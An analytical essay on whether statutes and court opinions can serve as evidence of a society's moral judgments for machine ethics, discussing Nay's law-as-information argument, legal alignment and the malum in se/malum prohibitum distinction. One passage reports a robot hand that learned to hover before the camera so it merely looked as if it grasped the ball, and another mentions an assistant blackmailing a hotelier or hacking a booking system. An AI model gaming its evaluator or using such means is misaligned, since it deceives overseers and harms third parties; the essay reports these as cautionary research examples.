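# Legal cases as evidence of moral judgment: what statutes and court decisions can teach a machine about ethics

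## What is to be learned, and from which records

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that recognise or follow moral considerations in their own decisions. A care robot may have to choose between respecting a patient's refusal of medicine and calling a nurse. The robot's builders need a source for the moral content of that choice, and some researchers propose using law, because statutes and court decisions record how a society settled real conflicts. Whether this could work depends on what courts write down and on what "a society's moral judgments" means.

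*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems of this kind and sorted them by a distinction used throughout the field. In a top-down system, people write moral principles into the machine, and it reasons from them. In a bottom-up system, the machine learns from examples that people have already labelled with a judgment, such as "acceptable" or "unlawful". Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

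Written principles make a machine's behaviour predictable, but they are hard to write. If the machine follows a rule strictly, the rule must include every exception, which makes it extremely long. Rules also conflict, so someone has to rank them in advance. Even a principle that nobody disputes may give little guidance. As *Principles2Plan* (2025) points out, what beneficence (roughly, doing good to others) requires depends heavily on context. A robot that follows it might wake one patient for a pill and let another sleep.

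If a machine learns from cases, its designer doesn't have to state the principle. The best-known example is probably Delphi, which, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), learned from 1.7 million human annotations of everyday moral situations. This approach has different risks. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the labels have to be consistent, that the machine may learn the wrong rule from them, and that it may fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. The designer also has to decide whose judgments to use. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, distinguish between datasets from experts and datasets from surveys of the general public, and *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) treats the choice between experts and laypeople as a substantive question.

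Law fits both approaches. Zhong and colleagues list systems that take their rules from traffic law, the Highway Code and the laws of war. These systems are top-down, with a legal text in place of a philosophical one. A court decision is much like a labelled example, because it records what happened and who won. The legal record (statutes, court decisions and the written opinions that explain them, taken as a body of data) therefore contains several different kinds of material, and a reader without legal training needs to be able to tell them apart.

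### Statutes, verdicts, opinions and precedents

A statute is a general law that a legislature passes. For example, a statute may forbid assault, and a court then decides whether a particular person committed it.

In a jury trial, that finding is the verdict, and a jury ordinarily gives no reasons for it. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines an acquittal as a judgment that the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks the defendant probably did it should still vote to acquit. So an acquittal does not establish that the defendant did nothing, still less that what he did was morally fine.

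An opinion is a judge's written explanation of the court's decision, as the Fifth Circuit Library's *Court Terms Glossary* puts it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a judgment typically contains five things:

- the facts of the case
- the disputed question of law
- the reasoning on that question
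- the ruling that answers it
- the result, meaning which side won

Lawyers call the ruling the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, and only this part of the opinion binds later courts. The other remarks are *obiter dicta*, things said in passing. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow or take into account.

The holding of a case can be hard to identify. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable to her although she had no contract with it. The holding could equally be about beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. Judges very rarely identify the holding in their judgments, and when they do, later courts are not bound by the exact wording. Those courts read the whole opinion and decide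 how general the ruling was. Anyone who wants to turn opinions into training data therefore cannot simply copy the holding from the text.

Most cases produce no precedent. The parties agree on the law but dispute the facts, and the court decides whose account to accept. A large collection of such cases would show many applications of a rule but contain little argument about whether the rule is good.

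Precedent also separates judges from ordinary moral reasoners. A person who doubts an earlier moral judgment will usually reconsider it, but a common-law court often cannot. It must follow the decisions of the courts above it, even those it believes were mistaken, unless it can point to a relevant difference in the facts. A ruling for a landlord may therefore reflect what the judge thinks is fair, or only that a higher court ruled for a landlord thirty years earlier.

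How much weight past cases carry depends on the legal system. Civil-law systems grew out of Roman law and prevail in continental Europe and many of its former colonies. ("Civil law" also means the law of private disputes, as opposed to criminal law.) According to the Robbins Collection's *The Common Law and Civil Law Traditions*, a civil-law judge establishes the facts and applies a comprehensive code, and the judge's decision shapes the law less than the work of the legislators who draft the code and the scholars who interpret it. In some civil-law systems lawyers may cite earlier cases, but officially the court has to justify its ruling from legislation or other legal materials. An earlier case is then at most good evidence of what the law already was, whereas in a common-law system it is part of the law.

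The contrast is easy to overstate. Civil-law judges interpret their codes too, and a chapter summary in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for The Civil Law Tradition* reports that scholars now see little difference between the traditions in how judges interpret the law. *The Emergence of Binding Precedent* (Liu, 2023) describes a long-standing claim that the two are converging, as single precedents gain force in civil-law countries and common-law courts apply the doctrine less strictly. Still, someone who wants a society's *reasons* would do well to start with judges' opinions in a common-law country, and to put more effort into codes and commentaries in a civil-law one.

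### Three meanings of "society's moral judgments"

If a machine learned everything this material could teach, what would it know about morality? The phrase "society's moral judgments" has at least three meanings, and people often switch between them.

It can mean popular morality, which is what members of a society actually judge right and wrong, as surveys or experiments could show. It can also mean what the community would settle on after deliberation, once people knew the facts, had heard from everyone affected and had noticed where their views contradicted one another. No survey measures this directly, because most people have not deliberated in this way. Finally, people sometimes use the phrase to mean what is in fact right, which could differ from both if a whole society had made the same mistake.

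Zhong and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of how people actually judge, from normative ethics, the study of how they ought to judge. Machine learning is best suited to descriptive ethics, because its answers can be checked against the judgments people actually make. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare moral judgment with image recognition, where a classifier's answer can be checked against whether the photograph in fact shows a giraffe. Whether objective moral values exist is controversial, and even philosophers who believe in them concede that they are harder to identify than objects in a photograph.

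Evidence of what people believe is right need not be evidence of what they would believe after deliberation, or of what is right. If a poll finds that most people in a town think landlords may turn away tenants with foreign surnames, it is excellent evidence of popular morality there. It is much weaker evidence of what the townspeople would think after a month of listening to the tenants, and almost no evidence that the landlords are right. Inferring the townspeople's deliberated view from the poll requires a premise about how people change their minds. Getting from that view to the truth requires a further premise, either that deliberation tends towards the truth or that being right just consists in surviving deliberation. Philosophers have defended both of these, but polling data cannot establish either. Conversely, a sound argument that the landlords act wrongly would not show what the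 town thinks.

Court opinions mix these meanings together, often under the same words. Canada's Supreme Court, for example, requires proof of harm before it will count a publication as criminally obscene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, "harmful" here means what the community regards as degrading or intolerable, so the court is consulting popular morality rather than a philosophical principle about harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges have to go further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Natural Law Theories* describes his view, a judge starts from the moral standards prevalent in the community but in the end has to apply the ones that the judge can accept as truly sound. A model that learned from both kinds of opinion without distinguishing them would mix reports of what people think with individual judges' attempts to get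 morality right.

### Must law have moral content?

If law necessarily had moral content, a learner could assume that any valid statute contained some. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether it does, and they fall into two main camps.

Legal positivists hold that the existence and content of law depend on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, what courts decided and what officials treat as authoritative. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Positivists can agree that a great deal of law follows morality; they claim only that a rule does not have to be just or wise to be law. Even a law that uses moral words may not follow morality, because precedent can slowly move a legal term away from its everyday meaning. For example, legal "murder" may require no intention to kill, and legal "fault"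 no blameworthiness.

Natural law theorists hold that the authority of law derives at least partly from its moral merit. They accept that a statute can exist as a social fact without passing a moral test. Their slogan, "unjust laws are not laws", means that an unjust statute does not bind people in the way law is supposed to. They also accept that much of law could reasonably have been different. Thomas Aquinas compared the lawmaker to an architect. In a modern version of the comparison, an architect hired to design a town's maternity hospital must make the ceilings more than two feet high but can choose most of the design. Similarly, any tolerable society needs rules against violence, theft and fraud, but the lawmaker can choose the details of a permit scheme. Natural law theorists add that once the lawmaker has chosen, people have a presumptive moral obligation to comply.

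For someone who wants to learn morality from law, the two camps are surprisingly close. Neither claims that every rule records a moral judgment about the conduct it forbids, so the learner has to check each one.

In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) argues that positivism is the right theory for someone who only wants to describe the law or predict what courts will do, and that a computer might become very good at this. He adds that someone who looks to law for moral guidance must make some moral judgments in interpreting it, because law otherwise leaves too much open to guide anyone. If Davis is right, a machine cannot get all its morality from law, since it needs some morality to read law for guidance. This seems most plausible for disputed questions at the edges of the law. It is less of a worry for an ordinary assault, because nobody needs a moral theory to work out what the statute forbids.

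### Three invented cases

The cases below are made up and set in a country where the law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. The third column is a guess at popular morality, not based on any survey.

| Case | Legal outcome | Moral verdict many people would give | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man beats a stranger in the street. | Conviction | Seriously wrong | Yes |
| A woman disposes of waste safely, but without the permit that the law requires. | Conviction | Little or nothing wrong | No |
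| A bystander lets a stranger drown when he could have thrown a rope at no risk. The family sues him. | Suit dismissed | Seriously wrong | No |

Lawyers would call the beating *malum in se*, wrong whether or not any law forbids it, and the waste disposal *malum prohibitum*, wrong, if at all, only because a law forbids it. A machine that used legal outcomes as moral labels would label the beating correctly, but it would also label the woman who did no harm as guilty and the man who watched someone die as innocent. The law is too strict in her case and too lenient in his, so a designer could not fix both mistakes by having the machine treat law as generally too strict or generally too lenient.

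Under the other meanings of "society's moral judgments", the woman's conviction in the waste case could be poor evidence of popular morality and somewhat better evidence of what people would conclude on reflection. Many people would see little wrong with a missing permit. After some deliberation they might take it more seriously, because a permit scheme does little good if everyone who feels confident about their own waste ignores it. A natural law theorist would say that the woman had a presumptive moral duty to apply for a permit.

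In the drowning case, the court answered a narrower question than the one a moral learner needs answered. The judge found only that the bystander owed the stranger no legal duty. The same judge might well write in the opinion that the bystander behaved disgracefully. That remark would be obiter dictum, so no later court would have to follow it, but it would be the most useful sentence in the file for learning about morality. A dataset that kept only the result would omit it.

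## The argument for learning society's values from law

John Nay, a researcher in legal informatics (the study of law as information that computers can process), makes the fullest case for using law in this way. In *Law Informs Code* (2023), he proposes that AI developers use democratically made law as their main source of information about what a society values. His argument has four premises, some weaker than others.

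### The premises

Nobody can write down in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation. During training, a designer usually scores a system's behaviour with a formula called a reward function, and the system learns to raise its score. The formula covers only some of what people care about. Nay gives the example of a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball while a human evaluator judged success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. The researchers who designed the training were experienced but did not foresee this. More capable systems can make the problem worse because they are better at finding unwanted behaviour that scores well.

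The second premise is that lawmakers have the same difficulty and have found ways to manage it. No one drafting a contract or statute can foresee every situation it will cover. So law contains standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", as well as rules, such as "drive no faster than 30 miles an hour". Judges and drivers can apply a standard to situations its drafters did not foresee. In this way, Nay argues, making and interpreting law turns "opaque human goals and values into legible directives".

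One of Nay's own examples is a reason for some caution here. In an experiment, fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and when the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the programs issued different numbers and types of citations. Nay uses this to show how hard it is to specify a goal, but the goal was already a law, and about as simple as laws get. A speed limit is more usable than a vague wish for safe roads, but someone still has to interpret it.

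The third premise is that legal questions have verifiable answers. A court can settle a disagreement about what the law requires, and short of that a developer can ask lawyers. Moral disagreements have no equivalent. This makes a machine easier to test, but the test checks only whether the machine got the law right. A model's answer would pass if it stated that the bystander in the drowning case owed the stranger no legal duty.

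Finally, Nay argues that the other available sources lack an authoritative way of combining people's views. Someone has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to merge them into one answer. When researchers run a survey or pay a crowd to label situations as right or wrong, as in the Delphi project, they make these decisions themselves. Developers who rely on their own beliefs don't consult anyone else.

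He also gives six reasons against making moral philosophy the main source. Its theories are too imprecise to build from, have had little testing outside universities, and contain no settled precedents. There is no procedure for getting a whole society to accept one theory, or for revising the theory as moral views change. Finally, companies want to avoid liability, so they have a much stronger motive to deploy a law-abiding machine than an unusually moral one.

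A democracy has a public procedure for deciding whose votes count, combining them and changing the result later. Nay concludes that public law (criminal, constitutional and administrative law, as opposed to contracts and other private arrangements) is the most legitimate source of societal values for a machine to learn from, and that ethics should have a secondary, complementary role.

### Concessions and a restatement

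Nay concedes several limits to this argument. Law partly reflects who has held political power, and special interests influence legislation. Historical injustice may have kept some areas of law from catching up with current views. Many values that people hold do not appear in law. Some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, coordinate behaviour without expressing any value. Public law is mostly about what not to do, so it may be a poor guide to what a machine should try to achieve. And if legislatures become more polarised, their statutes will represent citizens less well.

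His remedy is to weight each part of the law by how much it expresses what people value, and he calls the method for doing this an open research question. It may be harder than that suggests, because judging whether one statute expresses citizens' values better than another requires some measure of those values that does not come from the statutes. Surveys are the obvious candidate, but law was supposed to be a better source than surveys.

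Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* later restated the argument more briefly, with some changes of wording. In 2023 the proper target was "democratically endorsed" law. In the restatement it is "democratically developed" law, which is a weaker standard because a legislature can develop a law that citizens would not endorse. Public law was "a high-fidelity lens" on societal values and is now "a lens", which leaves room for distortion. The project previously covered AI models in general and now aims to specify objectives for "Legal and Regulatory AI systems". These could be ordinary edits, but they all make the claim more modest. The restatement keeps the concession about political power and the claim that law should be the core framework.

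The restatement also says that developers will need ethics where law is silent or prejudiced, though Nay adds that the silence is useful information. How useful it is depends on what a machine infers from it. In the drowning case, a machine should infer from the missing duty only that lawmakers have not chosen to compel rescue, not that people there don't mind what the bystander did.

### Authority and evidence

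The argument supports two claims that are easily confused. *Law as authority* is the claim that a machine should follow the law because it was made legitimately, whether or not it reflects morality. *Law as evidence* is the claim that the law shows what a society judges right and wrong.

A law can have democratic authority without being good evidence of popular morality, and vice versa. Suppose a parliament follows proper procedure and raises the retirement age, although two-thirds of voters think this is unfair. A machine that processes pensions should apply the new age, but it would be mistaken to infer that most people think the new age is fair. Now suppose a dictator polls his subjects carefully and forbids exactly what they consider wrong. His criminal code would be excellent evidence of popular morality but would have no democratic authority.

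The two claims therefore rest on different premises:

| Premise | Does law as authority need it? | Does law as evidence need it? |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify their values in advance. | No. A machine with a complete list of values might still have to obey the law. | Yes, as the reason to learn values from a record. |
| Law provides usable directives. | Yes | Yes, and a learner must also be able to work back from the directive to the value behind it. |
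| Courts can settle what the law requires. | Yes, or the machine may not know what to obey. | Only in part. A ruling settles what the law is, not what people think of it. |
| A legitimate process produced the law. | Yes | No |
| The content of law tracks what people value. | No | Yes |

Nay treats law as an authority when he calls it the most legitimate source available, and as evidence when he calls public law a knowledge base of societal values. The invented waste case shows why a designer's choice between these views matters. If law is an authority, a machine that handles waste should get the permit, so learning that rule causes no error. But a machine that treats law as evidence may learn that people regard a missing permit as a moral offence, when most probably don't.

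### Does a legitimate law report what people value?

A fair procedure can produce laws that don't match public opinion, so using law as evidence of that opinion needs a further argument. Nay takes one from the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats, so they have good reason to study it. A statute is therefore "a handy aggregation of the polling data on which the legislators relied", weighted by their expert sense of which polls to trust. A machine can infer from a ban on employers discriminating against LGBT workers that disapproval of such discrimination is widespread, and from a ban on using phones while driving that people think the combination is dangerous.

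The argument depends on legislators' fear of losing office, not on legitimacy, and a dictator who is afraid of a revolt has a similar incentive. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how strong the incentive is. Voters have to notice the statute and care about it enough to change their vote, even if they agree with the legislator about everything else.

The claim that statutes reflect public values is more plausible for famous statutes than for obscure ones. This weakens one of Nay's reasons for preferring legislation to polls, which is that pollsters ask only about mainstream issues, not local ones. On obscure and local matters, legislators have little polling data to aggregate, and few voters will vote them out for guessing wrong. On prominent issues the incentive is stronger, but polls exist there too. His better argument is that poll results are very sensitive to wording and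 sampling, whereas legislators have their jobs at stake. That is a reason to trust a prominent statute over a single poll, but a weaker reason to trust it over a dozen polls with different wordings.

Statutes can also become outdated, because the incentive acts on the legislators who pass them, and they then stay in force until someone repeals them. Nay suggests that newer legislation could give a more current picture of citizens' attitudes. Favoring recent statutes would help with old ones that nobody has repealed, but doing so mechanically would also discount the prohibition of murder, which is ancient and about as good a guide to popular morality as any law.

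The larger problem with applying this argument to court decisions is that it concerns legislators. Many judges never face an election, and those who do are supposed to follow statutes and precedent even when voters would prefer something else. Nay treats statutes as the better source for what people value, and cases as a way to teach a machine how to apply a general directive to particular facts. Even if he is right about statutes, showing that court decisions reveal a society's morality would need a separate argument, perhaps that judges record moral reasons in their opinions and that those reasons are widely shared.

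A defender could reply that law reflects what a society concludes after debate, which shouldn't be expected to match a poll. Nay does emphasize political deliberation. But this reply makes law evidence of the community's deliberated view rather than of popular morality, and it assumes that real legislatures deliberate well. It also fits badly with the argument from McAdams, because a legislator who fears the next election has a reason to follow the attitudes voters already have, not the ones they would reach after deliberating.

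### A lower bound and a coach

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, claim less for law. They survey research on "legal alignment", designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Builders can make a system comply with the content of the law, borrow methods of legal interpretation to handle unclear instructions, or use legal concepts as a model for problems of trust and cooperation. They call legal alignment a "lower bound", not a "catch-all solution", and say it should complement other approaches.

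In the first approach Kolt and colleagues describe, a machine would follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. A system that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims about it, even if fraud law didn't formally cover AI systems. They find some support for this in recent statutes from California and New York, whose lists of risks from advanced AI models include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. They also point out that some legal rules depend on a person's intent, and it isn't clear what that means for a machine. Another difficulty they raise is that someone has to choose the jurisdiction, which could be where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live.

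This argument treats law mostly as an authority. Kolt and colleagues say that the advantages of legal alignment come mainly from law's public legitimacy, and their argument does not require that statutes reflect what people think. The drawback is that a machine can meet the lower bound and still behave badly. It would not beat the stranger in the street, but the law in the invented country would allow it to leave the rope where it was.

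Some AI companies publish a "constitution" or "model specification", a document that sets out how their systems should behave. Kolt and colleagues write that work on alignment has generally overlooked law, concentrating instead on following users' instructions, advancing developers' interests and avoiding harmful behaviour. They add that companies' choices about which principles to include are often opaque. This is a judgment about the field as a whole, not a count of what each document requires. A company could instruct its model to obey every applicable law and still make no use of law as a source of moral knowledge, because such an instruction treats law only as an authority.

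Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, defends what he calls a law-first approach. He also contributed to the survey by Kolt and colleagues, so the two works are not independent support for the idea. Earlier writers, he says, mostly treated law as a way to identify when a machine misbehaves. Boeglin would also use it as a source of worked solutions that a machine can imitate.

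His example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when a room costs $1,000. Boeglin divides the difficulty into four problems:

- Control: the assistant has to stay on task and not make bookings without authorisation. Law has duties of obedience and loyalty for this.
- Orientation: it has to know whom it works for. The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, would have it serve the user and not pick the room that pays its developer a higher commission.
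- Divination: it has to work out what the user wants from a short instruction, and courts have long experience of filling gaps in contracts.
- Ethics: it should not get a cheaper rate by blackmailing the hotelier or hacking the booking system, even if the user wouldn't mind.

Only the last of these is about society's moral judgments. The other three concern how to serve someone faithfully, where a legal solution could be useful because it works, whatever the public thinks of it. The idea of law as a coach is probably most convincing there. The ethical examples are a weak test because blackmail is a crime that most people would also call wrong, and a machine could learn to avoid it from almost any source. The hotel booking example includes none of the hard cases, where law and morality differ.

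### Objections from readers

Nay developed his argument for United States law, and it assumes a democracy. When he posted a shorter version online, readers objected that laws differ between countries, and even within them, on matters such as reproductive rights. One pointed out that a machine aligned with sharia might embody values that fit poorly with secular Western law. Nay replied that it would be worth looking for principles common to many legal systems. That might work for violence and contracts, but it would leave out sex, marriage and religion, where legal systems disagree. The objection is weaker against a more modest proposal, in which a machine would treat each country's law as evidence of that country's values, but not of humanity's.

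Another objection was that laws can be unjust. He answered that nobody claims otherwise, and that no other process would win enough acceptance to settle questions for a whole society. This has some force as a defence of law's authority, but injustice raises a different problem when law is used as evidence. Like the poll about landlords and foreign surnames, an unjust law may accurately reflect popular morality, and a machine that learned from it would learn the prejudice too.

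The same critic wrote that law is only a partial expression of human values and has no special claim over other non-fiction, novels or poetry, and that a very advanced system could draw its own conclusions from all of them. The argument's proponent replied that the serious rival to law is ethics, not poetry, and that law has public acceptance and a working procedure. But acceptance and procedure are reasons to obey law. A novel can be good evidence of what people value without anyone having voted for it, and researchers have no reason to leave out a useful source because it lacks authority. So the critic seems to be right that law has no special claim as evidence, and the reply supports only its authority.

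Readers also pointed out that much of ordinary morality never reaches a court. Lying and making a child cry, for example, are not generally illegal. And where everyone agrees, conflicts rarely arise, so the law may contain little about those matters. He replied to the first point that ethics has a place in how a machine treats its own user, who can choose the ethical framework, but cannot settle what the machine owes to everyone else. He agreed that the second point illustrates well why law needs other approaches beside it, and said that a blend might be the most fruitful. This position is more favorable to ethics than the article, which gives it a secondary role.

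The most important objection for safety was that a machine can understand values without caring about them. The critic argued that a very advanced machine would almost certainly understand democratic law, and that the danger is its indifference to that law. The argument's proponent replied that developers would have to check the machine's understanding, because many legal standards are vague and much of what lawyers know is not written down. Another reader added that many arguments about dangerous AI depend on how hard it is to specify what people want. Both replies concern what the machine knows, and neither gives it a reason to care. However, the objection does not weaken the case for using law as evidence of people's values, because a machine could learn those values without sharing them, just as a fraudster can know what his neighbours think of fraud.

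## Why legal rules mix moral and non-moral content

Nay's plan to weight each part of the law by how much it expresses what people value is hard to carry out because legislatures don't separate moral rules from other rules. For more than five hundred years, lawyers have distinguished offences that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*) from those that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*). But most real offences have elements of both, and judges who try to sort them often disagree.

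### What the terms mean

In *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, Lee and Sarch start from the usual idea that malum in se conduct is wrong whatever the law says, but they define malum prohibitum more exactly. It is conduct that is not wrong independently of the law, and any explanation of why it is supposed to be wrong must rely substantially on the law. "Supposed" leaves open whether the conduct is wrong at all. In the United States, for example, a trader who receives more than $10,000 in cash commits a crime by not reporting it to the tax authorities. Hardly anyone would have thought that failing to report it was wrong before the government set up its rules against money laundering.

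Whether an act is malum in se, or wrong in itself, depends on how much of its wrongness the law explains, rather than on whether it was wrong before there was a law against it. Nobody could lie on Form 1040, the US income tax return, until the government created the form, but lying in a solemn statement to the government is still plausibly wrong in itself. The form only supplied a new way to do it. Similarly, the federal crime of wire fraud requires the swindler to use wire, radio or television, but the act is wrong because it is a swindle.

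Lee and Sarch write as if there were moral facts, but they invite readers who doubt this to replace "is wrong" with "is considered wrong" in the definitions. Someone who wants to learn popular morality should use the second wording. Under that wording, the same offence can be malum in se in one society and malum prohibitum in another, and can change class as opinion changes.

### From royal pardons to modern courts

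Gray (1995), in *Eliminating the (Absurd) Distinction Between Malum in Se and Malum Prohibitum Crimes*, traces the distinction to an English decision of 1496, when it marked a limit on royal power. The king could give someone advance permission to do something merely prohibited (malum prohibitum), but not something malum in se, because the rule against it came from a higher law than his. The distinction also determined how the law classified accidental killings during another offence, which were murder if that offence was malum in se and manslaughter if it was malum prohibitum.

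In the 1760s, William Blackstone's *Commentaries* on English law included the distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*) and acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them (*mala prohibita*). He wrote that murder, theft and perjury "contract no additional turpitude from being declared unlawful", because a legislature that forbids them is only declaring God's rules. If Blackstone was right, a statute against murder is about the best evidence of morality available, because it restates a moral rule. Jeremy Bentham replied in 1776 that the distinction had no meaning and, being "so shrewd, and sounding so pretty, and being in Latin", did not need one. He also pointed out that Blackstone had put theft in both classes.

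American courts adopted the distinction from England and largely equated it with the one between crimes that judges had recognised at common law and crimes that legislatures had created by statute. This must once have been a fairly useful test. Hasnas (2026) argues in *Second Thoughts about First Principles* that the common law of crime was much more limited than statutory crime is today.

Two changes made the test useless. After the Civil War, American states wrote the old crimes into penal codes, so murder became a statutory crime like any other. Legislatures were also adding a new kind of crime. *Regulatory Crimes and the Mistake of Law Defense*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that in the second half of the nineteenth century Parliament, Congress and many local authorities began to make it a crime to break health and safety rules, whether or not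 the conduct was blameworthy in itself. English lawyers called these crimes regulatory offences, and Americans called them public welfare offences.

Courts kept using the Latin terms. In March 1995, Gray searched a legal database and found 410 American decisions since 1980 that mention "malum in se". A definition from the Supreme Court of Washington State, in *State v. Anderson* (Alexander, 2000), shows what judges tend to mean by it. Seattle police had stopped Thaddius Anderson for a traffic violation and found a handgun under the driver's seat. An earlier felony conviction made it a crime for him to possess one, but he said that the car and the gun were his cousin's and that he had not known the gun was there. Alexander wrote for five of the nine judges that the prosecution had to prove Anderson knew about the gun.

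In a dissent in *State v. Anderson* that three other judges joined, Ireland defined a malum in se offence as one that is "naturally evil as adjudged by the sense of a civilized community", and a malum prohibitum offence as one that is wrong only because a statute makes it so. The first definition, which Ireland took from a 1905 North Carolina case, combines two of the meanings of "society's moral judgments". "Naturally evil" sounds like a claim about what is in fact wrong, while "as adjudged by the sense of a civilized community" sounds like a report of what people think. Because both definitions are in a dissent, they are not part of what the court decided.

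### Sorting offences from the statute book

A criminal statute describes an act and attaches a penalty to it, whichever kind of offence it creates. The size of the penalty is not much help. Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, gives the example of a person who offers paid investment advice in the United States without registering with the government. The advice may be honest and the client may understand the risks, but the adviser can still go to prison for up to five years. (This is Youngjae Lee, not the Lee of Lee and Sarch.)

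Even judges, who know the facts of a case as well as the statute, find it hard to separate acts that are wrong in themselves (malum in se) from acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them (malum prohibitum). In 1947 the Tennessee Supreme Court heard the case of a driver who crashed and killed two people while speeding on the left side of the road. It held that his driving was only malum prohibitum and that his manslaughter conviction was unjustified. In 1964 the same court upheld the conviction of a driver who knew he was drowsy, drifted into the wrong lane and killed someone, holding that his driving was malum in se. Gray also discusses seven drunk-driving cases and finds that courts treated the offence as malum in se in four of them but not in the other three. Courts can therefore disagree about very common offences, though Gray deliberately picked unusual cases, so we can't tell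 from them how often courts disagree in general.

Whether a court labels an offence malum in se or malum prohibitum has legal consequences that have little to do with morality. If an offence is malum in se, the defendant may have a right to a jury, and the prosecution may have to prove intent. A defendant can therefore gain from having a court declare his alleged offence evil, and in all four of those drunk-driving cases the defendant got a jury trial as a result. Around 1970 three federal courts held that industrial pollution was only malum prohibitum. Gray finds this hard to believe as a moral judgment, and he is probably right, but it meant that the prosecution didn't have to prove what the companies knew, and the companies lost all three cases. A machine that took the courts' labels at face value would learn from these decisions that polluting a river is morally trivial, even though their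 effect was to make polluters easier to convict.

Youngjae Lee suggests dividing up the wrong within each offence instead of sorting whole offences. He writes:

C<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>d</sub> + C<sub>a</sub>

C<sub>t</sub> is a person's total culpability. C<sub>a</sub> is the part that comes from the badness of the act itself, and C<sub>d</sub> is the part that comes from disobeying a prohibition. Two drivers might both knowingly exceed the speed limit, one knowing that he is driving dangerously and the other reasonably believing that he is driving safely. C<sub>a</sub> is well above zero for the dangerous driver and close to zero for the safe one. Both have the same C<sub>d</sub>, whatever its value. The formula also applies to the most serious crimes. If assisted suicide is sometimes justified, a person who helps someone to die may do nothing that is wrong in itself, but still disobeys the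 law against killing.

Lee and Sarch worry that this makes it hard to say what counts as one act. Perhaps the dangerous driver commits two offences at once, dangerous driving and speeding, one of each kind. The choice between these descriptions matters less for a moral learner than what the record contains. If the record shows only a conviction for speeding, the two drivers look identical. The learner needs to know about the traffic, the weather and the driver's state of mind to find out whether C<sub>a</sub> was large or small.

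### Four kinds of mixture

The moral and non-moral parts of a rule can fit together in several ways, and a learner can go wrong differently with each.

Some legal rules settle a coordination problem. Traffic is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and neither side is morally better. Gray quotes the criminal law scholar Jerome Hall, who pointed out in 1947 that the choice of side is a convention but the need to separate traffic going in opposite directions is not. Hall added that such laws do not exist in the Sahara. The moral content is a duty not to endanger people, and once everybody else is keeping right, that duty requires keeping right too. A machine that learned only from French cases might conclude that driving on the left is wrong in itself. If it also learned from British cases, it could find the duty that both countries share, to keep to the side that other drivers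 expect.

The definitions do not clearly classify driving on the wrong side of the road. Lee and Sarch mention it among possible mala prohibita, but one could also say that the law contributes only incidentally, as with Form 1040, by creating a new way to commit the old wrong of endangering people. The second description seems better when the road is busy, and the first when it is empty and nobody is in danger.

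Other rules make a vague moral duty precise. The police cannot easily enforce a duty to drive with reasonable care, so officials set a speed limit, such as 30 miles an hour. The duty has moral content, but the exact number has very little, because nothing changes morally between 30 and 31. If officials chose the limit sensibly, it is still a useful estimate of where danger usually begins, and a driver who exceeds it needs to justify doing so. But 40 may be safe on a clear morning, and 29 may be reckless in fog outside a school, so a machine that treated the limit as the moral boundary would misjudge both cases.

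An age of consent works in the same way. The moral duty is not to exploit people who are too young to consent, but the legislature had to choose an exact age. Courts have disagreed about whether a defendant's liability should depend on the younger person's age alone. In 1964 the California Supreme Court allowed a man to argue in his defence that he had not known the girl was under age. Few courts elsewhere followed, and in most states a defendant was liable whatever he believed. Decisions under the two approaches are evidence of different things, although the statutes may have almost the same wording.

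A third kind of rule gives people a duty within a fair scheme. Nobody owes the state a particular sum until there is a tax law, but once there is, a person who doesn't pay leaves others to cover the cost of roads and hospitals he also uses. The duties to contribute a fair share and not to lie about one's income have moral content. The rate, the deadline and the layout of the form mostly do not, though a rate can be so unfair that it becomes a moral matter. Licences are similar when the scheme protects the public.

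The rule on reporting cash payments is further removed from any moral duty. It is what Lee and Sarch call a proxy crime. Legislatures want to stop money laundering, which happens in secret, so they also make it a crime to fail to file a report, because that is easier to detect. Laundering is the wrong they care about, and a trader who merely forgot the paperwork had no part in it.

The text of a licensing statute may not show whether the rule has any moral content. Two towns could have identically worded laws against braiding hair without a licence. In one, the licence requires a hygiene course that prevents infections. In the other, established salons lobbied for an expensive licence to keep competitors out. Someone who braids hair without a licence arguably does something slightly wrong in the first town and nothing wrong in the second, but a reader would need to know the laws' history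 and effects to tell them apart.

Finally, some rules forbid conduct whose morality people dispute, such as using drugs or buying sex. Some people think the conduct is wrong in itself, and others think it would be fine if it were legal. Nearly everyone agrees that selling drugs to children and forcing someone into prostitution are wrong, so rules against those acts have moral content under either view. People disagree about whether the rules still have moral content when only consenting adults are involved, and a statute shows at most which side had enough votes when it passed.

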